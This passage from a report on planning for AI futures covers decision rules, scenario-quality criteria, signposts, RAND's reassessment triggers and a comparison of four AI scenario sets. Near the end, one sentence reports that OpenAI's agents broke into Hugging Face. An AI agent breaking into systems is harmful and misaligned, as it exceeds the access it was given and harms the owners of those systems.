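| Full programme | 50 (50) | 45 (20) | 50 (0) | 50 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the small scheme. The rule uses no probabilities, but its result depends on which scenarios the ministry includes in the table. Without the rapid scenario, waiting and the small scheme would tie, each with a largest regret of 15. Any scenario in the table counts in full, even if its odds are one in a million.

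Average costs give a useful second check. If $s$, $m$ and $r$ are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, the small scheme costs less on average than waiting when

$$15s + 25m + 60r < 40m + 120r, \quad \text{or} \quad s < m + 4r.$$

The average probabilities from all four surveyed groups easily satisfy this condition. The full programme can beat the small scheme only if rapid progress is more than two-thirds likely, and no group's average is that high. The economists and the superforecasters can therefore disagree about slow progress and still recommend the same policy.

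An even simpler method is to work out how likely a scenario has to be before a measure is worth its cost. Suppose a measure costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, but only under rapid progress. Its expected benefit is $100r$, so it pays if

$$100r > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 10\%.$$

On average, the economists, the superforecasters and the public each gave rapid progress a probability above 10%, although at least a quarter of each group put it at 7% or less. If the measure worked only half the time, the threshold would rise from 10% to 20%, above all three averages. A ministry that could not absorb a loss of 100 might still buy protection at a lower probability, as homeowners do with fire insurance.

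### Robust decision making

In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a plan and use a computer model to calculate how it performs in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on a different combination of assumptions. They look for the conditions that the plan's failures have in common, change the plan to handle those conditions, and run the model again. They ask how likely the conditions are only after they know which ones make the plan fail.

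In a study for a Southern California water agency, RAND researchers found that the agency's plan became very expensive if, at the same time, the climate turned drier, imported water supplies shrank and less rain soaked into the ground. The agency could then watch for those changes and prepare extra measures in case they came. By comparison, the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* gives officials only five futures to test a policy against.

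The labour ministry could use a model that varies how fast AI improves, how long companies take to adopt it, and how many displaced workers find new jobs. The small scheme would probably fail if companies adopted AI faster than the ministry could hire trainers. To prepare for this, the ministry might sign contracts with colleges in advance, which would cost money even if AI progress were slow.

The method still depends on hidden weights if analysts judge a plan by the share of futures in which it works, because counting futures treats them as equally likely. That share also depends on the range of futures the analyst chooses to test. Suppose a plan fails whenever companies take less than three years to adopt AI. If the analyst spreads the tested adoption times evenly between one and ten years, the plan fails in 22% of futures. If the analyst extends the range to twenty years, it fails in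 only 11%.

The weights don't matter when one plan does at least as well as every other in every future, or when all the probabilities that anyone seriously defends lead to the same choice. The ministry's decision meets only the second condition. Waiting is cheapest if progress is slow, so a minister who chooses the small scheme to keep average costs down is betting that $s$ is less than $m + 4r$, even if the minister never writes down a probability.

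## How can a scenario set be evaluated?

Readers can evaluate a scenario set by asking whether it is well made, whether people judge better after using it, and whether events have stayed within the range it covers. A set can pass one of these tests and fail another. Wack's first scenarios for Shell were well made but led to no action. A set that ranges from a complete halt in AI to superintelligence next year will probably contain whatever happens, but it does little to help a planner.

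Anyone can check how well a scenario set is constructed as soon as it is published. Testing whether the set improves judgement requires an experiment, and comparing it with events can take years.

### Five criteria for a well-made scenario

Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), who study intelligence analysis, devised a scheme for scoring how well a scenario is made. In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, they took five criteria from earlier work and described what earns a high, medium or low score on each. The table gives the descriptions for high and low scores.

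| Criterion | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Describes drivers and outcomes, considers assumptions and gives relevant background | Describes little more than the outcomes, or little more than the drivers |
| Relevance | Refers to at least three contexts, such as politics, the economy and security | Refers to one context or none |
| Plausibility | Links specific drivers clearly to specific outcomes, and both to the assumptions behind them | Does not link drivers to outcomes |
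| Coherence | Contains no contradictions | Contains more than one contradiction |
| Transparency | Follows up the possible effects of every outcome | Follows up none |

The name "plausibility" is misleading here, because a scenario scores high if its author explains how one thing leads to another, even if the explanation is unconvincing. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues also treat plausibility as a central quality of scenarios, and distinguish it from probability, consistency and desirability. For instance, a consistent scenario can still describe something that could never happen.

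"Transparency" in this scheme means tracing second- and third-order effects. If AI systems do most bookkeeping unaided, for example, fewer young people will train as bookkeepers, and ten years later few people may be able to tell whether the accounts are right. A scenario set also needs transparency in the ordinary sense, meaning that readers can see how its authors arrived at it, but the scheme does not score this.

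### The experiment with the cone of plausibility

*Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* applied the five criteria to the cone. The researchers trained people to use the method, then asked them to suppose that the Turkish government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country and to write scenarios for the next six months. Participants wrote an average of three scenarios each.

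The scenarios in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* were significantly more likely to score high on coherence than on any other criterion. Best and worst cases were as good as baselines, although Wicke and colleagues had suggested that extreme scenarios might be less plausible. The order in which a person wrote the scenarios mattered more than their type, and the first was significantly more likely than later ones to score high on relevance and on following up effects. A group that uses the cone could compensate by having different people start with different scenarios, so that they don't always write the baseline when they are freshest.

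A separate study gives some idea of how people do without the cone. For the same task, Wicke and colleagues trained 40 final-year students at a Turkish university to brainstorm by writing down every idea that came to mind and then sorting them. The students had up to 110 minutes and each wrote three to six scenarios, for a total of 135. Of these, 98.5% scored high on coherence, 62% on transparency, 60% on relevance, 56% on completeness and 52% on plausibility. Students who wrote more scenarios did not write worse ones.

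People produced about three scenarios each with either technique, and both sets scored highest on coherence. Coherence is probably the least informative of the five scores, because a short story with few claims has little room for contradictions. To find out whether the cone improves on brainstorming, researchers would have to assign people at random to one or the other and score all the scenarios together.

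The brainstorming study also had an unplanned test. The students wrote in early December 2015, and a few weeks later Turkey made the decision they had imagined. Nobody had asked them for forecasts, but their first scenarios contained 176, and 44% of these came true within six months. That figure is hard to interpret because most of the forecasts were general, such as that other countries would help Syria, and nobody knows how many a well-informed person would have got right. The researchers compared accuracy with the number and kind of forecasts but not with the quality scores, so the study cannot show whether higher-scoring scenarios were more accurate.

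Both studies concern a political decision over six months. An AI scenario for 2035 has to cover more drivers over a much longer period, and its author can't rely on everyday knowledge of how the world works. The students were also writing in a foreign language. They had all received the same training, so the study does not show what effect the training had.

The five criteria apply to one scenario at a time, so five nearly identical scenarios could all receive full marks. Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, therefore look at the set as a whole. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025), in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, add creativity to the criteria, which should reward authors for describing unfamiliar futures. For AI, creativity is at least as important as coherence, because a set that covers only familiar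 futures can score well on all five criteria and still omit the future that occurs.

### Does using scenarios improve judgement?

The main benefit of a scenario set may come from taking part in making it. In *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, Nick Hughes (2011), an energy researcher and not the historian of electric power, distinguishes exercises whose content directly supports a decision from those whose main benefit is what participants learn along the way. If most of the benefit is of the second kind, people who only read the published set will miss it. That would be a problem for AI scenarios, which small teams mostly write for others to read.

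Experiments disagree about whether scenario exercises improve probability estimates. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that the exercises made experts' estimates worse. He asked people to imagine in detail several ways that Canada's or Japan's future might go. As they did so, they raised their probabilities for one future after another, until the total was well over 100%, although only one of the futures could happen. The experts who were most open to other points of view, and who normally forecast best, inflated their probabilities most.

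The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that half of all bookkeepers will lose their jobs by 2035. An adviser then describes three possible main causes: cheaper agents, a change in the law and a recession. Each sounds believable, so the minister gives them 20%, 15% and 15%. The total has risen to 50%, although the minister has learned nothing new about bookkeepers.

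In 1987 Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol found that giving people several scenarios did not make their sales forecasts more accurate. In 2013, however, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is described as a gain instead of a loss. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues published field experiments in which experts on freight transport judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. The experts judged an investment more favourably if it had done well in the scenario they used, and less favourably if it had done badly. After using several scenarios, they also tended to prefer more flexible investments.

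Training can improve forecasts too. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course of less than an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments. The course improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with an untrained group. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between about 0.178 and 0.188. But the course taught several skills, so the gain may not have come from the part on scenarios.

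These studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Schnaars and Topol tested whether people could predict a single correct sales figure, which scenario planners don't usually promise. Meissner and Wulf measured how much wording swayed people, and Phadnis and colleagues measured which investments people preferred. A person can become less easily swayed by wording and more interested in flexible plans without getting better at predicting sales.

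Tetlock's result conflicts more directly with the training result, since both concern probabilities. Tetlock was also one of the researchers behind the training. According to Wicke and colleagues, the course began by teaching people that the probabilities of separate outcomes have to add up correctly, which is the rule that Tetlock's experts broke. This probably explains the difference, and it suggests an easy precaution. After a scenario exercise, someone could write down the probabilities and scale them to total 100%.

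None of these experiments used AI scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson do discuss AI, but they argue from research on other subjects. They repeat an example of how a set of scenarios can distort policy even if each scenario is possible. In 1960, 90% of RAND's scenarios for nuclear war began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was very unlikely. Planning for that attack encouraged the armed forces to keep weapons ready for instant launch, which made an accidental war more likely. A government whose AI scenarios nearly all begin with a race against China could similarly prepare to move fast and neglect accidents.

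One favourable example is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack. The attack never came, but the exercise showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash. A planner can evaluate an AI exercise the same way, by asking what gaps it exposed and whether anybody closed them. An experiment would be better still. A ministry could give half its officials an AI scenario set and the other half an ordinary briefing, then compare the two groups' probability estimates and policy choices.

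### Did events stay inside the set?

Events can fall outside a scenario set in at least two ways. A measurement can fall outside the range of every scenario, as METR's horizons did in May 2026 when they passed all four of the OECD's curves. Each driver can also stay within its range but combine with the others in a way that no scenario covers. This would happen to the British set of 2026 if AI became very capable but was little used.

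A scenario set deserves more credit for containing the actual outcome if its range was narrow. Suppose one team's scenarios for the share of software changes that go unread in 2030 run from 5% to 40%, and another team's run from 0% to 95%. If the true share is 35%, both ranges contain it, but the first team gave planners much more information. If the true share is 60%, the first team's range misses it, while the second team's contains it but is still too wide to be useful.

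A single miss is also hard to judge, because scenario writers rarely say how often they expect one. A miss counts against a team that meant to cover every plausible outcome, but a team that meant its range to hold nine times out of ten should expect to be wrong occasionally. Writers could clarify this in advance by stating in one sentence how surprised they would be by an outcome beyond their most extreme scenario.

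### Choosing signposts

Planners can compare scenarios with events before 2030 by watching for *signposts*, which are observable events or measurements that show which scenario the world is moving towards. The best signposts are likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others.

In the earlier example about software, the baseline had people reading most of the code that matters, while in "Trusted checks" automatic checks had replaced them. Suppose a group considers only these two and gives "Trusted checks" a 20% chance. It chooses as its signpost that, by the end of 2028, large insurers charge a software company the same premium whether or not a person reads its code. The group thinks this has an 80% chance of happening under "Trusted checks" and a 10% chance under the baseline. If it happens, the odds in favour of "Trusted checks" become

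$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 2,$$

or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. If the date passes and insurers still charge more for unread code, the odds become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.056,$$

and the probability drops to about 5%. The deadline matters, because without one the group could go on waiting for the insurers and never count their silence as evidence.

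By contrast, a signpost such as "agents get better at long programming jobs" is nearly certain in both scenarios, so observing it gives almost no evidence for one over the other. People often choose such signposts because they are easy to measure and sound important. METR's time horizon had the same weakness in the first few months of the OECD's scenario set, when the three growing curves were only minutes apart.

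In their RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates for AGI as weak ones. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it separates scenarios. Computing power can grow quickly both in a future where AI transforms the economy and in one where companies overbuild and lose their money.

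A signpost also has to appear early enough to act on. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI systems have shown they can do, and labour policy on observed effects such as lay-offs. They add that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years of legislation and administration to build. A labour ministry that needs three years to set up retraining therefore can't wait for mass unemployment before it starts. It could watch job advertisements for junior clerks instead, although these also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

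Benchmarks become less useful as signposts over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, when it was released in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Researchers also found that GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Planners are safer using tests whose questions developers cannot see, and safer still using several different measures.

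### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider scenarios in which AGI is a long way off if, for example, AI systems can complete software engineering projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

They call these "reassessment triggers", but warn elsewhere against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. The appropriate response also depends on circumstances nobody can specify beforehand. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger requires a review but leaves the response open, though someone has to be responsible for calling the review.

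#### Software projects of several weeks

This trigger was met almost at once. On 2 March 2026, RAND's researchers were still checking web pages for their report. On 10 April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the first results of a test by METR and Epoch AI as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

In the full test, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced in June, an AI system must rebuild 25 real programs without seeing their source code or getting human help. Each rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including in tests the system never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. If the engineer worked 40 hours a week, the model was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast.

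It may be too early to declare the trigger met. The best model scored only 56%, and according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, every model fails on the most complex programs. Epoch AI also warns that the models had probably seen the original programs in training. Memorisation doesn't fully explain the results, since models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. A more basic limitation is that the original program defines the correct output exactly, whereas most engineers spend much of a long project finding out what the customer wants.

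That probably explains why METR's time horizon, which covers a wider mix of tasks, was somewhere above 16 hours that spring rather than several weeks. On the fairest reading, AI has met the trigger for projects with an exact, checkable target but not yet for software engineering in general. Sarma and colleagues did not specify which kind of work they meant, so two officials could honestly disagree about whether a review is due.

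The rate of change is easier to agree on. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the testers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool. Budgets also affect the result, so a signpost can look unmet only because the testers spent too little. The Decoder reports that many programming benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, whereas one MirrorCode run cost $2,600.

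#### More than half of AI research

Whether AI has passed the 50% mark depends on the measure. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Measured by code written, the trigger was met months ago, at one company. The share of research and development that Claude leads had not reached 50% by August, but another six months of growth at the same rate would bring it to about half.

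The second measure is closer to what Sarma and colleagues describe, because writing code is only part of research. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Sarma and colleagues anticipated this problem. They note that the most informative data belong to the companies, and recommend that companies record them in a standard form they could later share with regulators.

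Even a clear result above 50% would be a weak signpost for distinguishing accelerating progress from steady progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace. A better signpost would combine the share of research that is automated with a measure of how fast AI is improving.

#### How far to trust the RAND report

Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of the report between October and December 2025. The human authors supplied the outlines and direction, then checked and revised the text. They found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and citations to nonexistent papers in the drafts. Each author checked every reference before publication.

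Some inconsistency remains. The table of indicators puts models "well below expert level" on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, but an earlier chapter says Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on it. People also leave such mismatches in long reports, so this one is weak evidence about the drafting method. But it matters to a planner who uses the table as a baseline for later comparisons.

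Other entries in that table were out of date within months. It lists FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as another test on which models fell well short of experts. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. The table also describes models as having limited ability to carry out complex security operations unaided, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Each entry in a list of signposts needs a date, and somebody needs to update the list, probably several times a year.

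### Four AI projects compared

The OECD paper and AI 2027 are the easiest of the four projects below to compare with actual events, because both give numbers for particular dates, but they are weaker on other criteria. The Centre for Future Generations shows the effect of particular events most clearly, and the British set is the most useful for a planner concerned with jobs and adoption. A planner could reasonably take the drivers from the British set, the branching events from the Centre and the practice of public grading from AI 2027.

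| | OECD | Centre for Future Generations | UK government | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers covered | Pace of progress in nine abilities | Nine yes-or-no parameters; job losses are not among them | Six, including adoption and jobs; no future with high capability and low adoption | Computing power, AI research, security and rivalry with China, in one fast history |
| How it marks contingency | Lists technical, financial and political causes, but combines them in one scenario | Splits each scenario into two endings at a distinctive event | Varies access and cooperation, usually along with other drivers | Splits into two endings at a committee's decision; tells earlier decisions as plain narrative |
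| How it marks preference | Names describe speed, not merit | Names describe events; relevance to policy decided some exclusions | First edition openly omitted benign futures; second added a more positive one | Authors disclosed that they wanted a more hopeful second ending |
| Openness about method | Gives the growth rules, with some confusing units | Prints its exclusion rules, so readers can find the errors | Explains the selection for the first edition, but not for the second | Published supporting models, in which critics found errors |
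| Probabilities | None | None | Experts voted on combinations for the first edition | Separate forecast dates, since revised |
| Possible signposts | Time horizons and ability ratings | Training compute and RE-Bench scores | Capability levels and driver scores for 2030 | Dated events, revenue, valuations and computing power |
| Comparison with events | METR's May 2026 result was above all four curves | Largest known training run of 2025 was below the lowest scenario | AI agents passed the low end of the first edition's scale by 2026 | Authors graded 2025 at about 65% of the story's pace |
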